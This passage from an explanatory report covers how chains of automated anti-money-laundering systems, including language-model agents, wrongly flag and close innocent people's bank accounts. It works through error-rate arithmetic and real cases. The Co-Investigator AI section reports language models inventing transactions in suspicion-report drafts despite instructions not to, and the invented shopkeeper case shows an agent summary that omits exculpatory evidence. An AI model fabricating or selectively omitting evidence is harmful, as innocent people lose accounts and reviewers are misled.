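# Contesting and correcting wrongful decisions made by chains of automated systems

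## How automated systems pass an accusation from one to the next

Banks in most countries must by law look for money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income) among their customers, and usually also for terrorist financing and dealings with people under sanctions. A bank must check who its customers are, monitor their accounts, and send the authorities a confidential report when something looks criminal, known as a suspicious activity report (SAR) or suspicious transaction report (STR). A large bank handles more payments than its staff could review, so software does most of the monitoring.

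That software is a chain, meaning two or more automated systems in which the output of one becomes the input of the next, whether within one firm or across several. One system produces a risk score, another uses the score to pick out unusual payments, and a third summarises those payments for an analyst. Systems earlier in the chain are upstream, and later ones are downstream. Sometimes the chain leads the bank to act against a person who did nothing wrong. The bank closes the person's account and files a fraud marker, which is a warning in a database that other firms consult, and those firms then turn the person away too.

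Someone in that position has to find out what happened, dispute it, get the mistake corrected everywhere it has spread, and recover the losses. An ordinary dispute with a bank is simpler, because one firm made one decision and can usually explain it. Losing a bank account is also serious. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), treats bank accounts as "a necessary part of daily life", and its *UK Payment Accounts* counted the UK among several countries with concerns about the scale of closures.

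### The stages

Firms divide the work differently and use different names for the parts, but a typical sequence looks like this.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who runs it | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check and risk score | Identity documents, address, occupation, expected use of the account | An open account with a risk rating, or a refusal | The bank, often with an outside identity-checking firm | Staff look at applications that fail the automatic checks or score high |
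| Watchlist screening | Names of customers and payees; lists of sanctioned people and politicians | Possible matches | The bank, with a vendor's lists and matching software | An analyst compares the match with the customer's details |
| Transaction monitoring | Payments and the risk rating | Alerts | The bank's monitoring software | People set the rules and thresholds, and rarely see a single payment |
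| Alert triage | The alert, recent payments, the customer file | A closed alert, or a case with a short summary | First-level analysts, increasingly with a language model | The analyst clears or escalates |
| Investigation | The case, a longer payment history, outside searches | A finding and a written account of it | Senior analysts, increasingly with a language model | The investigator judges whether the activity is suspicious |
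| Suspicion report | The case file and a draft narrative | A report to the national authority | The bank's reporting officer | The officer decides whether to file |
| Decision to close | The case and any earlier reports | A closure notice, or an account that stays open | A manager or committee at the bank | Whoever approves the closure |
| Fraud marker | The bank's finding and the customer's identity | An entry in a shared database | The bank files it, the database operator holds it | Staff at the bank confirm that the case meets the database's standard |
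| Refusal by the next firm | A new application and the marker | A refusal | The second firm's account-opening software | Possibly nowhere |

Monitoring software commonly applies tighter thresholds to customers with a high initial risk score, so a bank that misjudges someone on the first day can keep raising extra alerts about that person for years. The FCA's *Financial crime controls at challenger banks* looked at newer, mostly app-based banks and found that some had customer risk assessments without enough detail, while others had none. These banks have little on file to explain a payment that later looks strange.

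An alert is only a signal that a customer or transaction needs checking. A simple rule might raise one whenever an account receives money from three or more people and sends most of it abroad within three days, which many innocent accounts will do. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a software vendor's guide to anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, allows five to ten minutes for the first check and two to eight hours for a senior analyst to investigate an escalated alert. These are a vendor's round numbers, but they suggest how little time an analyst has to notice that an alert has an ordinary explanation. The bank then closes the alert as a false positive (an alert against someone who did nothing wrong), watches the customer more closely, files a suspicion report or ends the relationship.

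According to the same guide, the officer who files suspicion reports is personally liable. This probably makes the officer more likely to file in close cases, since an unnecessary report does them little harm and missing a launderer might end their career.

Reports also have consequences further down the chain. US bank examiners use a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of banking regulators. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law here) divides the middle of the chain into five components: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing, and monitoring activity that continues afterwards. The manual treats the five as interdependent, so a breakdown in one can harm the others. FFIEC also instructs examiners to check whether a bank has procedures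 for escalating accounts with repeat reports and for considering closure after continuous suspicious activity, so the bank's own past suspicions become grounds for closing an account.

Often nobody outside the bank tests a suspicion report. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites Danish figures for 2023 showing more than 80,000 reports, fewer than half of which received follow-up. A bank can therefore base a second report on the first, and close the account because of both, when no one else has ever looked at the evidence. Banks also tend to file reports and close accounts at around the same time. The UK's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports there, described a substantial increase in reports from challenger banks as they ended customer relationships. This made the FCA concerned about how well those banks had checked their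 customers.

All five FFIEC components sit inside one bank, and the fraud marker carries the accusation outside it. In Britain, the marker might go into the National Fraud Database, which the membership body Cifas runs. The short entry identifies a person and a type of misconduct, and a second bank's software may need little more to score an application as too risky.

Each stage passes on less information than it received. Monitoring software takes in months of payments and outputs a rule name and a score. The triage summary is a few sentences long, and the marker is just a category. Evidence in the customer's favour, such as a payment reference or an explanation given at the counter, is easy to lose because later stages can run without it.

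### Language models in the middle of the chain

Until recently, people did nearly all the work between the alert and the finished report. Banks have a strong reason to automate it. The FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not adjust its volume of alerts solely to suit its existing staff, so a bank with too many alerts must hire people or find software to process them. That software is now often an agent, a program in which a language model chooses a step, such as a database query or a news search, and uses the result to choose the next one.

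*AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing illicit funds on blockchains, sets out this loop exactly. The agent begins with a history $H_0$ that contains only the case: the blockchain, a time window and some initial clues. At round $t$ the model produces a decision

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(g, D_T, H_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, $g$ is general guidance on tracing funds, $D_T$ describes the operations on offer, and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened so far. The decision is either one or more further queries, whose results join the history, or a final submission. The investigation ends when the model stops requesting data and produces a valid result. For a person under investigation, the important term is $H_{t-1}$. Every query depends on what came before, so an early misreading affects which evidence the agent retrieves next, and an analyst who relies on the agent's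 file will not see what it never retrieved.

The Danish work by Axelsen and colleagues describes a whole chain of agents in unusual detail. The chain is a prototype that the team built in eight weeks with a start-up that was applying for an EU licence to provide crypto-asset services. It runs from customer onboarding through monitoring, triage and investigation to a drafted suspicion report.

The first stage applies ordinary rules, with no language model involved. The team scored 816,227 transactions in game-related NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item) from the marketplace OpenSea against known patterns of laundering and market abuse. The rules produced 3,055,724 alerts, or nearly four per transaction, because each trade has a buyer and a seller, the rules flag new wallets (a wallet is roughly an account), and one trade can set off several kinds of alert. Counting by transaction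 alone, Axelsen and colleagues put the suspicious share at 4.5%. The alert total is therefore a much better guide to the next stage's workload than to the number of suspects.

The alerts go into a database, which triggers a coordinating agent. This agent calls an investigation agent, which uses the risk scores and a store of rules and earlier analyses. The design also provides for further agents to detect anomalies and write reports. Permissions and thresholds limit what each agent may do, and exceptions go to another agent or a person through a structured handover. Each run leaves a log of the agents' actions, handovers and stated rationales. This is a fuller record than many human investigations leave, and it would be valuable to anyone trying to reconstruct a mistake.

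One case file from the prototype shows how an accusation can grow. A buyer's wallet triggered an alert with a score of 10 because it was new. The agent then found repeated trades back and forth with one seller over 30 days, at around $60 to $65 each, below the level that requires identity checks. The file lists this as potential wash trading (sham trades that make an item look in demand), gives an overall risk of 70, and ends with a suspicion report ready to send. It also records that there was no sanctions problem. The suspicion may well be right, but two friends trading game items back and forth at a steady price would leave much the same record, and the file includes no such explanation.

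The prototype takes under a minute to produce a case that would take an analyst about two hours. Axelsen and colleagues imagine a game studio with 450,000 alerts a year, enough to occupy more than 480 full-time staff, and suggest that six to eight people might be enough to oversee the agents. On those figures, eight people would have about two minutes of working time per alert. The agents would presumably clear most alerts and send people only the exceptions, but then the agents would determine what counts as an exception.

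The evaluation did not establish whether the accusations were true. Compliance specialists judged how well the drafts were made by comparing them with the Danish authority's template for a good report. No regulator had formally accepted the system, and no firm had used it at scale. Axelsen and colleagues say later research should examine the risk that errors compound over longer chains.

The core of a suspicion report is a narrative of who did what, when, where and how, so a language model is a natural choice for drafting one. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first gave general-purpose models the raw case data and asked for a draft. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 (both now several generations old), handled straightforward cases. In complicated ones they invented interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing, and investigators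 spent as much time correcting the drafts as they had saved.

Their own system divides the task among several agents. One labels the likely type of crime, a planning agent calls up specialists for that type, another searches news and sanctions lists, and another writes the narrative. A validation agent then checks the draft before a human investigator edits it. This check can probably catch some of the errors behind a wrongful accusation. The validation agent compares amounts, dates and identities with the original data, so it should reject an invented payment. It also checks that the narrative agrees with the specialist agents' findings, but if those findings are mistaken, a draft with correct amounts and a wrong interpretation could still pass.

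Six investigators from a financial technology company gave the drafts an average rating of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for time savings. *Co-Investigator AI* reports these ratings as 70% completeness and 61% time savings, but nobody appears to have measured the time saved.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem of interpretation more directly. Its model must cite evidence for each recommendation and separately list any contradictory or missing evidence. The system then makes small, plausible changes to the case and checks that the recommendation and its rationale change coherently. The method scored 0.98 for citation validity and 0.88 for evidence support. The gap matters because a citation can point to a real payment that does not support the summary's claim about it.

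Agents have also reached the first stage of the chain. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an assistant for identity checks that answers analysts' questions from a customer database. Its instructions require the model to cite data, avoid speculation and point out missing information. They also require the direct answer first, which is convenient for a busy reader but puts the conclusion before the grounds for it.

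During 2026 this moved well beyond prototypes. First National Bank of Omaha, a US bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses one agent for deeper checks on higher-risk customers and another for sanctions alerts. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, reports that the agents cut the time spent on this work by 50%. Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026) reports a similar claim by the bank about research on fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The bank's compliance officer also favours the agents because investigators who gather information by hand all start from different places. A common starting point is an advantage, but when it is wrong, every investigator starts from the same error.

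FIS, whose systems hold the transaction records of thousands of financial institutions, announced its own agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, in May 2026. The Canadian bank BMO and the US bank Amalgamated were the first to work on it. By 16 October it was on general sale, according to a company release that Targeted News Service carried, and FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reported that banks outside the FIS client base could buy it too. The agent gathers the evidence when a case opens, compares the activity with known patterns, and presents the highest-risk cases to an investigator. FIS promised that investigators would "remain in control of every decision" and that each conclusion would link back to its source data. It also promised fewer false positives, but the three measures it listed for evaluating the agent, which were cost per case,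 low-value manual work and review time, would not show a rise in wrongful closures.

AI also helps draft suspicion reports. KPMG's article *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* cites qualitative research which found that targeted uses already fill in 50 to 70 percent of report narratives.

People still sign off on the important steps in most of these designs. Human review means examination by a person with the authority, time and information to change the outcome, and whether the sign-off meets that standard depends largely on what the person sees. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. An analyst who has only the summary is badly placed to do that, because a summary based on a misunderstanding can read as fluently as an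 accurate one.

### The shopkeeper

In an invented case, a shopkeeper in Britain has run a small grocery for eleven years and keeps her account at bank A. Her parents live abroad and need care. Each month her three brothers pay her £200 each, she adds £200, and she sends the £800 to her parents in their local currency. Bank A gave her a medium risk score when she opened the account, because the shop takes cash. One spring, a new monitoring rule flags her account because money comes in from three people and most of it leaves the country within three days.

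Bank A's triage agent opens the alert and retrieves six months of transfers, which show pounds coming in from three people and foreign currency going out. An unlicensed currency exchange would produce the same pattern, and the agent's summary describes the activity as one. Every amount and date in the summary is correct, but it omits that the three senders share the shopkeeper's surname. It also omits the payment reference, "Mum and Dad", because the agent never queried that field.

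An analyst with a long queue accepts the summary and escalates the case. The senior investigator works from a file that opens with the same summary, and the reporting officer sends a suspicion report. Bank A closes the account and files a fraud marker. Its letter to the shopkeeper gives no reason, partly because telling a customer about a suspicion report can be a crime. Three weeks later she applies to bank B, whose software finds the marker and refuses her within a minute. Her suppliers' direct debits fail, and she has no account to receive the day's card takings.

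The mistake is now in bank A's case file, the authority's records, the shared database and bank B's list of refused applicants. Only bank A has the payment references that would clear her up to the last transfer, and it believes it has already interpreted them correctly.

The terms for what the shopkeeper might do next are worth distinguishing, though writers on automated decisions often use them interchangeably. To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and should be overturned. She contests the closure when she shows bank A who the three senders are and says that she has never exchanged currency for anyone.

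Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision, while accepting the first decision as valid. She could ask her brothers to pay their parents directly, so that no future account of hers shows the pattern. This is decent practical advice, but it treats an ordinary family arrangement as the problem and leaves the marker in place.

Redress means putting a wrong right by reversing the decision, correcting records, compensating the person harmed or preventing a repeat. For the shopkeeper, it would include reopening her account, removing the marker, getting a fresh decision from bank B and compensating her for lost trade. The triage agent would also need to be repaired so that it checks payment references before the same thing happens to another family. She could win her argument with bank A and still get very little of this. If bank A reopens the account but leaves the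 marker in place, bank B will keep refusing her.

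## How many flagged and closed accounts belong to innocent people

The shopkeeper is invented, and nobody knows how many real customers are in her position. Banks and regulators publish counts of alerts, reports and closures, but they rarely check afterwards which of the people involved had done anything wrong. Readers still often treat the counts as measures of how many people were innocent. Some arithmetic helps show what the counts measure and why accurate software can still flag mostly innocent people.

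### Two error rates

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a system flags, while the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are innocent. Banks usually say "false positive rate" when they mean something closer to the false discovery rate. The two rates differ greatly when criminals are rare.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its monitoring software flags 90% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else (the false positive rate). That makes 900 launderers and 19,980 innocent people, so 95.7% of the 20,880 flagged people are innocent. The software works fairly well, but most of the people it flags are innocent because the bank has 999 innocent customers for every launderer.

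In general, if a share $\pi$ of customers launder money, and the system flags a share $t$ of the launderers and a share $f$ of the innocent, then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + t\pi}$$

An alert must pass through triage and a closing stage before the bank closes an account. Triage passes on 90% of the flagged launderers and 10% of the flagged innocent people. The closing stage closes the accounts of 90% of the remaining launderers and 50% of the remaining innocent people.

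| Stage | Launderers remaining | Innocent people remaining | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| After monitoring | 900 | 19,980 | 95.7% |
| After triage | 810 | 1,998 | 71% |
| Accounts closed | 729 | 999 | 58% |

The bank closes 1,728 accounts, and 58% of them belong to innocent people. These wrongful closures affect only one in a thousand of its innocent customers. That rate is useful to someone choosing a bank. But a complaints handler dealing with a customer whose account has already been closed needs the 58% figure, and so does a second bank reading a fraud marker that the first one filed.

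These percentages depend heavily on the number of launderers, which no real bank knows. If there were 10,000 launderers instead of 1,000 and every stage worked as before, the innocent share of closed accounts would fall from 58% to 12%. With 100 launderers, it would rise to 93%. So the 58% is not an estimate for any real bank. Producing one would require an estimate of the number of launderers as well as knowledge of how well the software performs.

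### Checks that share an input

A chain with three stages looks safer than a single decision. Whether it is depends on how differently each stage treats innocent and guilty people, which is easiest to see by following the ratio of innocent people to launderers:

$$999 \times \frac{0.02}{0.90} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.50}{0.90} \approx 1.37$$

The ratio starts at 999 innocent customers per launderer. Each stage multiplies it by the share of innocent customers passed on divided by the share of launderers passed on. A small fraction means the stage separates the two groups well, and a fraction of 1 means it does not separate them at all. After the last stage, the ratio is 1.37 innocent customers per launderer, so about 58% of the remaining customers are innocent.

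Suppose the closing stage mostly relies on the triage summary and passes 90% of both the innocent people and the launderers, so its fraction is 1. The bank closes about 2,527 accounts, of which 1,798, or 71%, belong to innocent people. This is the same share as among the accounts triage escalated. An extra 799 innocent people lose their accounts. Closing 90% of the escalated accounts at random would have produced the same mix.

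This can happen even when the reviewer is diligent. The innocent customers still flagged after triage are disproportionately those whose summaries left out the ordinary explanation for their activity. An investigator who could clear half of a random set of innocent customers by reading their full files may clear very few of these customers by reading only their summaries. A bank that tests its investigators on fresh, complete files will therefore overestimate how many mistakes they catch at work.

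If two reviewers each wrongly uphold flags against 10% of innocent people, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% are wrongly flagged by both. If both make the same mistakes because they read the same summary, the figure stays at 10%. Ten reviewers could all agree with the summary of the shopkeeper's case, while one who opened the payment list would see "Mum and Dad". A further check is useful mostly when it adds new information, such as the original payments or an answer from the customer. A language model that rereads another model's case file adds very little.

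### What the 90–95% figure counts

The most repeated statistic in this field is that 90 to 95% of monitoring alerts are false positives. The Columbia University white paper *Detecting Financial Crimes* gives this as the average for most systems in use. In a guest post on a software vendor's site, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst credits the figure to a report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC.

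That report is probably a PwC paper from 2010 about tuning monitoring software. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, lists it among four sources for a wider range of about 70 to 95%. The other three came from EY, Bain and McKinsey between 2018 and 2020. All four firms advise banks, and none of the sources is a regulator or court. Redhead, a financial crime consultant who used to work at HSBC, also interviewed 63 people in banking, regulation, law enforcement and technology. The range they mentioned most often was 80 to 90%, and the figures seemed to have barely changed in decades. So the number at least fairly summarizes what people in the industry see.

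However, they see alerts that investigators dismissed. Redhead defines the industry's false positive rate as the proportion of alerts that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. In a process diagram by PwC (2019), the investigator likewise either considers an alert suspicious and reports it, or treats it as a false positive and does no further work. "False" therefore means that the alert was not reported, and nobody has established that the customer was innocent. The rate also counts alerts, not customers, so one customer with a busy account can generate dozens of false positives.

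At the invented bank, if each flagged person has one alert, triage dismisses 18,072 of the 20,880 alerts, and the bank would report this as a false positive rate of 87%. That rate includes 90 alerts that belong to launderers. It also omits the 1,998 innocent people whom triage escalates, because the bank's statistics group them with the launderers it caught. Bank A would likewise have recorded the shopkeeper's alert as a success, since it led to a suspicion report.

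The well-known figure of 90 to 95% counts alerts that analysts dismiss, and most of the customers involved never hear about them. The people who lose their accounts are largely in the other 5 to 10%, so the figure is a poor measure of wrongful closures.

### From alert to report

Surveys and official returns give a better view of that smaller group, though they use different ratios. The Bank Policy Institute, a US banking association, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. In Britain, the FCA has published totals for banks and building societies, covering both internal reports to their reporting officers and the reports those officers forward to the National Crime Agency.

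| Who counted | What the share measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute, 2017 | Alerts that became suspicion reports | 4% |
| EY's 2018 survey, as Redhead gives it | The same, by type of business | 0.2% in capital markets, 1% in wealth management, 5% for corporate customers, 14% in retail banking |
| Redhead's interviews, 2020 | The same, for conventional software | Usually 2–10% |
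| Redhead's interviews, 2020 | Alerts raised by bank staff that became reports | 50–60% |
| FCA, 2024/25 | Internal reports that the officer forwarded | 37% |

The British figure is higher largely because it starts from internal reports, and most weak alerts never become one. It has also fallen since 2019/20, when reporting officers forwarded 51% of the 924,014 internal reports they received. In 2024/25 they received 1,684,712. Either the officers have become more selective or the people and systems that send them reports now pass on weaker suspicions, and the totals don't show which.

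Several of Redhead's interviewees attributed the gap between staff and software in the table to staff checking whether the activity made sense before they flagged it. For example, a cashier might know that a grocer sends money abroad to support her parents, but a rule about foreign transfers does not take that into account.

None of these ratios measures guilt. The Bank Policy Institute itself describes US suspicion reports as "not reflections of guilt". Among the banks in its survey that recorded law enforcement inquiries, the median bank received follow-up on 4% of its reports. The banks also rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. A median of roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a report, and 0.3% were the subject of a follow-up inquiry.

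An unused report is weak evidence of either guilt or innocence, so the remaining 96% of reports did not necessarily concern innocent people. Investigators may lack time to pursue a report, or may save it until another case makes it useful. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value and that authorities kept most of the rest for later use.

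According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026), Dutch banks filed nearly 250,000 reports in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, yet the national financial intelligence unit's investigations could not show how many related to money laundering. The court's full report in Dutch, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), adds that the unit does not know which reports nobody has looked at. Dutch banks must report transactions that are merely unusual, a lower threshold than in most of the EU, so their totals are not directly comparable with other countries'. New EU rules will remove that difference in 2027.

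### Machine learning and the shrinking alert pile

Vendors promise large improvements. NICE Actimize's *Silencing the Noise*, an undated brochure, advertises up to 85% fewer false positives from software that predicts how likely each alert is to matter. Resistant AI, another vendor, says one client's analysts went from filing one report for every 23 alerts they investigated to one for every three after its software began ranking the alerts. Both results were published by the companies selling the products, and independent tests from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

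The numbers may well be accurate. An 85% cut would save the invented bank's analysts a great deal of work, since 18,072 of its alerts are never escalated. If the software removes 85% of those alerts and the rest of the chain stays the same, the bank's reported false positive rate falls from 87% to 49%. But the bank still escalates the same 1,998 innocent people and closes the accounts of the same 999, so its false discovery rate at the end of the chain is still 58%.

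A model could reduce wrongful closures by recognising the innocent people whom analysts escalate by mistake, but the usual training data make this difficult. Redhead explains that banks commonly train these models on past cases, so the models rank a new alert by its resemblance to alerts that led to reports or that investigators discarded. If investigators have long reported families who pool money for relatives abroad, the model will rank alerts about such families highly. Resistant AI states that its software put 98.6% of the alerts that led to reports in its high and medium categories, which is good agreement with the analysts but doesn't show whether they were right.

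The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, recommends in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that banks also train models on cases raised by staff and on official demands for records. This would help somewhat, because police demands at least come from outside the bank's own chain, although they are not verdicts either.

Retuning existing software can also improve the ratio. One head of monitoring at a European institution told Redhead that doing this regularly had helped raise the share of alerts that became reports above 30%. DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026) reports that the large Dutch banks expect to cut around 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as AI takes over routine work. If the software mainly removes alerts that people would have dismissed anyway, fewer people may be enough.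 But if the remaining people also have less time for each escalated case, the last fraction in the chain moves towards 1.

### Accounts closed in Britain

Britain has one of the few official series on customers whom banks drop. Banks ended 45,091 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2016/17, and the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) reports 453,230 for 2024/25. This tenfold rise in eight years is uncertain because the FCA asked firms only for their best efforts in the first year, while they adapted their technology, and warns that those figures may not reflect the true picture.

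The total also depends on which firms it includes. The series covers about 243 retail and wholesale banks. WilmerHale's *The FCA's First Annual Financial Crime Survey Results* (2018), a law firm's summary of the first survey across all kinds of firms, gives 375,000 dropped customers, over eight times the 45,091. A separate FCA total for closures by banks and building societies rose 85%, from 256,176 in 2019/20 to 473,556 in 2024/25. This increase is a safer guide than the tenfold one.

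Between 2021/22 and 2024/25 the same banks and building societies dropped 30% more customers while forwarding about 5% fewer suspicion reports, so the reports do not explain the recent part of the rise. They also refused 1,076,895 would-be customers over financial crime in 2024/25, nearly three times as many as in 2019/20. That total presumably counts a person once for each bank that refuses them, so a single marker can add to it several times.

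These figures include criminals. Firms must count any relationship they ended mainly because of financial crime, and the FCA notes that this covers criminal behaviour by the customer, such as benefits fraud. Siddell (2025), in *Debanking crisis*, a report for the broadcaster GB News, described the previous year's closures as half a million "innocent consumers" losing their accounts. There were actually 408,218 closures, and nobody had checked how many of the customers were innocent, so we can't assume that they were all innocent or all guilty.

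No bank or regulator publishes the share of flagged and closed accounts that belong to innocent people, and current records would barely support an estimate. In 2023 the FCA asked 34 firms how many accounts they had closed for any reason, including dormancy. The middle half of firms reported closing between 0.2% and 3.4% of personal accounts in a year, and the FCA judged the data too inconsistent for an average. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) reports that many firms had to correct the reasons they had recorded for closures after checking files by hand. Many had also entered "other" for large numbers of cases, and some files were missing or too brief to explain the decision.

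Complaints can't show how many closed accounts belong to innocent people, because people who complain are not a random sample. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* reports that some banks were wrong in more than three in ten disputed closures, but that rate may not hold for closures nobody disputed. A proper estimate would require an independent re-examination of a random selection of closed cases.

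### Who bears the false alarms

An average error rate can hide large differences in risk between groups, even when no rule mentions nationality or religion. Suppose a fifth of the invented bank's customers have close family abroad, and laundering is equally common among them and everyone else. The monitoring rules flag 6% of the innocent customers with family abroad and 1% of the other innocent customers. The overall false positive rate is 2%, but customers with family abroad make up 60% of the innocent people flagged. If later stages treat all flagged customers alike, 0.3% of innocent customers with family abroad lose their accounts, compared with 0.05% of the other innocent customers.

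The best evidence on real groups comes from the Netherlands. The Algemene Rekenkamer examined 217 reports that eight banks had filed in 2023 on suspicion of money laundering. In 61.8% of them the subject had a foreign-sounding surname, well above the share of the population with a migration background. Names associated with the Middle East and eastern Europe stood out.

The auditors called this an indication of discrimination but did not call it proof. Migrant workers, for example, may more often be caught up in labour exploitation, which produces reportable payments. A disproportionate share of reports also does not necessarily mean a disproportionate share of mistakes, which the auditors could have measured only if they had known which of the 217 people were innocent.

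The reports used to illustrate the findings are invented but modelled on real ones, because the report database is a state secret. In one, a woman receives a little over €150 from relatives in small payments and explains that it is for her sister's operation in Iraq. The bank sees no transfer to Iraq and she stops answering its questions, so it ends the relationship and reports her. Her explanation and the bank's evidence are both incomplete, and the sum is small.

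Comparing types of organisation is more informative, because the businesses that would be expected to face more checks reported few. Restaurants and bars handle a lot of cash and count as a high-risk sector, yet 70% of the 149 hospitality businesses that the auditors spoke to reported no experience of bank checks. Mosques reported frequent questions, even about transactions that involved no cash or foreign transfers. Catholic and Protestant churches had far fewer such problems by the time of the audit. The evidence on mosques and churches comes from interviews with umbrella bodies, so it describes their experiences but can't show what share of them were affected.

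Individual rulings show that banks sometimes treat a name as a warning sign. DutchNews' *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) covers two cases in which the Dutch human rights institute found that the bank ING had discriminated. In one, ING had blocked a €100 transfer because the recipient's name was Arabic. DutchNews' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025) reports that the bank apologised the following year for how it questioned customers.

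The consultancy KPMG ran a survey for the finance ministry. According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), 264 of the 2,498 respondents said that a bank or payment firm had discriminated against them in the previous two years, and 47% of those 264 had a non-Western migration background.

In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, the head of the Dutch banking association attributes the extra checks to the law, which requires banks to investigate transactions with countries on high-risk lists. People with family in Syria, Afghanistan or Turkey make more of these transactions, so they would face more checks even without prejudice. This probably explains many cases, and it closely matches the 6% and 1% example. But it does not reduce the burden on these customers, and it cannot explain why ING blocked €100 over a name.

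British evidence is more limited. Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA that people with "Muslim-sounding" names were more likely to have applications rejected. Charities said they struggled to meet requests for information, and small businesses that handle a lot of cash reported being refused because banks expected them to be expensive to check. Some people with learning disabilities could not get an account because the bank assumed they needed someone with power of attorney. The FCA could not calculate rates from these reports because many firms did not record which sectors their rejected customers came from.

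### The case for tolerating false alarms

Banks have serious reasons for accepting many false alarms. They cannot be sure what laundering looks like, and they rarely find out whether a suspicion was right. A fraud victim usually calls the bank, but, as one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". A criminal can also spread payments over several banks so that no single bank sees the pattern. A rule narrow enough to spare most innocent people will therefore miss a lot of crime.

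Regulators punish banks for missing suspicious activity. ING in 2018 and ABN Amro in 2021 each paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle Dutch cases over weak anti-money-laundering controls. US authorities have fined banks that limited alerts to the number their existing investigators could handle. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress on behalf of the banking industry, said that compliance officers had powerful incentives to trigger as many alerts and file as many reports as possible.

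The Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, argues that supervisors' expectations push banks to report any payment they cannot fully verify as legitimate, and to build new systems that would catch every case the old one reported, a policy it calls "no SAR left behind". It wants banks to be allowed to switch off rules that almost never find anything useful. The group has an interest in lighter duties for banks, but customers would benefit from this change too.

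The argument for tolerating false alarms is strong when an analyst can clear the alert in five minutes. It is much weaker for closures and fraud markers, where the innocent person bears the consequences of the bank's caution. If the invented bank changes its monitoring so that it flags 0.5% of innocent customers instead of 2%, and catches 70% of launderers instead of 90%, it closes about 250 innocent people's accounts instead of 999. It also closes 567 launderers' accounts instead of 729. This spares between four and five innocent customers for each additional launderer who keeps an account. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good trade, but a bank that faces fines for only one of the two errors is unlikely to weigh them equally.

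Some of the harm can be avoided without this trade-off. In the version where the closing stage trusted the summary, switching to a reviewer who examines the original payments and clears half of the innocent people would keep 799 of their accounts open, and the bank would still catch all 729 launderers. Analysts would have to review about 2,800 escalated cases, or about 13% of the 20,880 initial alerts.

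## Finding the system that made the mistake and the firm that must answer

A real case in Spain closely resembles the shopkeeper's. *False Positives* (2025), a podcast by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), drew on a six-month investigation into whether automated systems had caused people to lose their bank accounts. One of these people was Atilio Andrade, an Ecuadorian who ran a small money-transfer business in Valencia. His bank blocked the accounts he used for the business and never explained why. He moved to another bank, which froze his accounts almost at once.

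AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* reports that Andrade asked for months before learning that the new bank had mistakenly labelled his transfers as currency exchange. An expert told the reporters that currency exchange counts as high-risk, so the label might have repeatedly triggered the bank's screening software.

Andrade's original bank first denied using artificial intelligence to enforce closures. The reporters then obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect possible money laundering. The bank then said that algorithms played a part in its decisions but a person always had the final say. The two answers may be consistent, since software that only raises an alert does not enforce a closure.

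The reporters had less evidence in France. Koffi Agodjro, an imam, was serving as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he discovered that a bank had closed his mosque's account. The bank gave no explanation, and the interior ministry told him that his case was not isolated. AlgorithmWatch concluded that it could not reliably confirm whether an algorithm had caused either man's problems.

Having a human reviewer doesn't settle the question, as the shopkeeper's case showed. Such reviewers are common. The chief compliance officer of La Banque Postale, a French bank, estimated that 17,000 to 20,000 people in Paris were assessing compliance alerts.

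Andrade's dispute lasted two years. Since then, Spain's central bank and Sepblac, the country's anti-money-laundering authority, have updated their recommendations to banks. Banco de España's *Banking restrictions to prevent money laundering* (2025) explains that banks must act proportionately and cannot close the accounts of entire groups without analysing the real risk each individual presents. A bank that follows this advice will at least have an individual assessment on file, which an investigator can use as a starting point.

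### Tracing the error backwards

The reporters could collect documents and ask questions, but they could not rerun the decisions. Someone with access to the banks' systems could change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changed:

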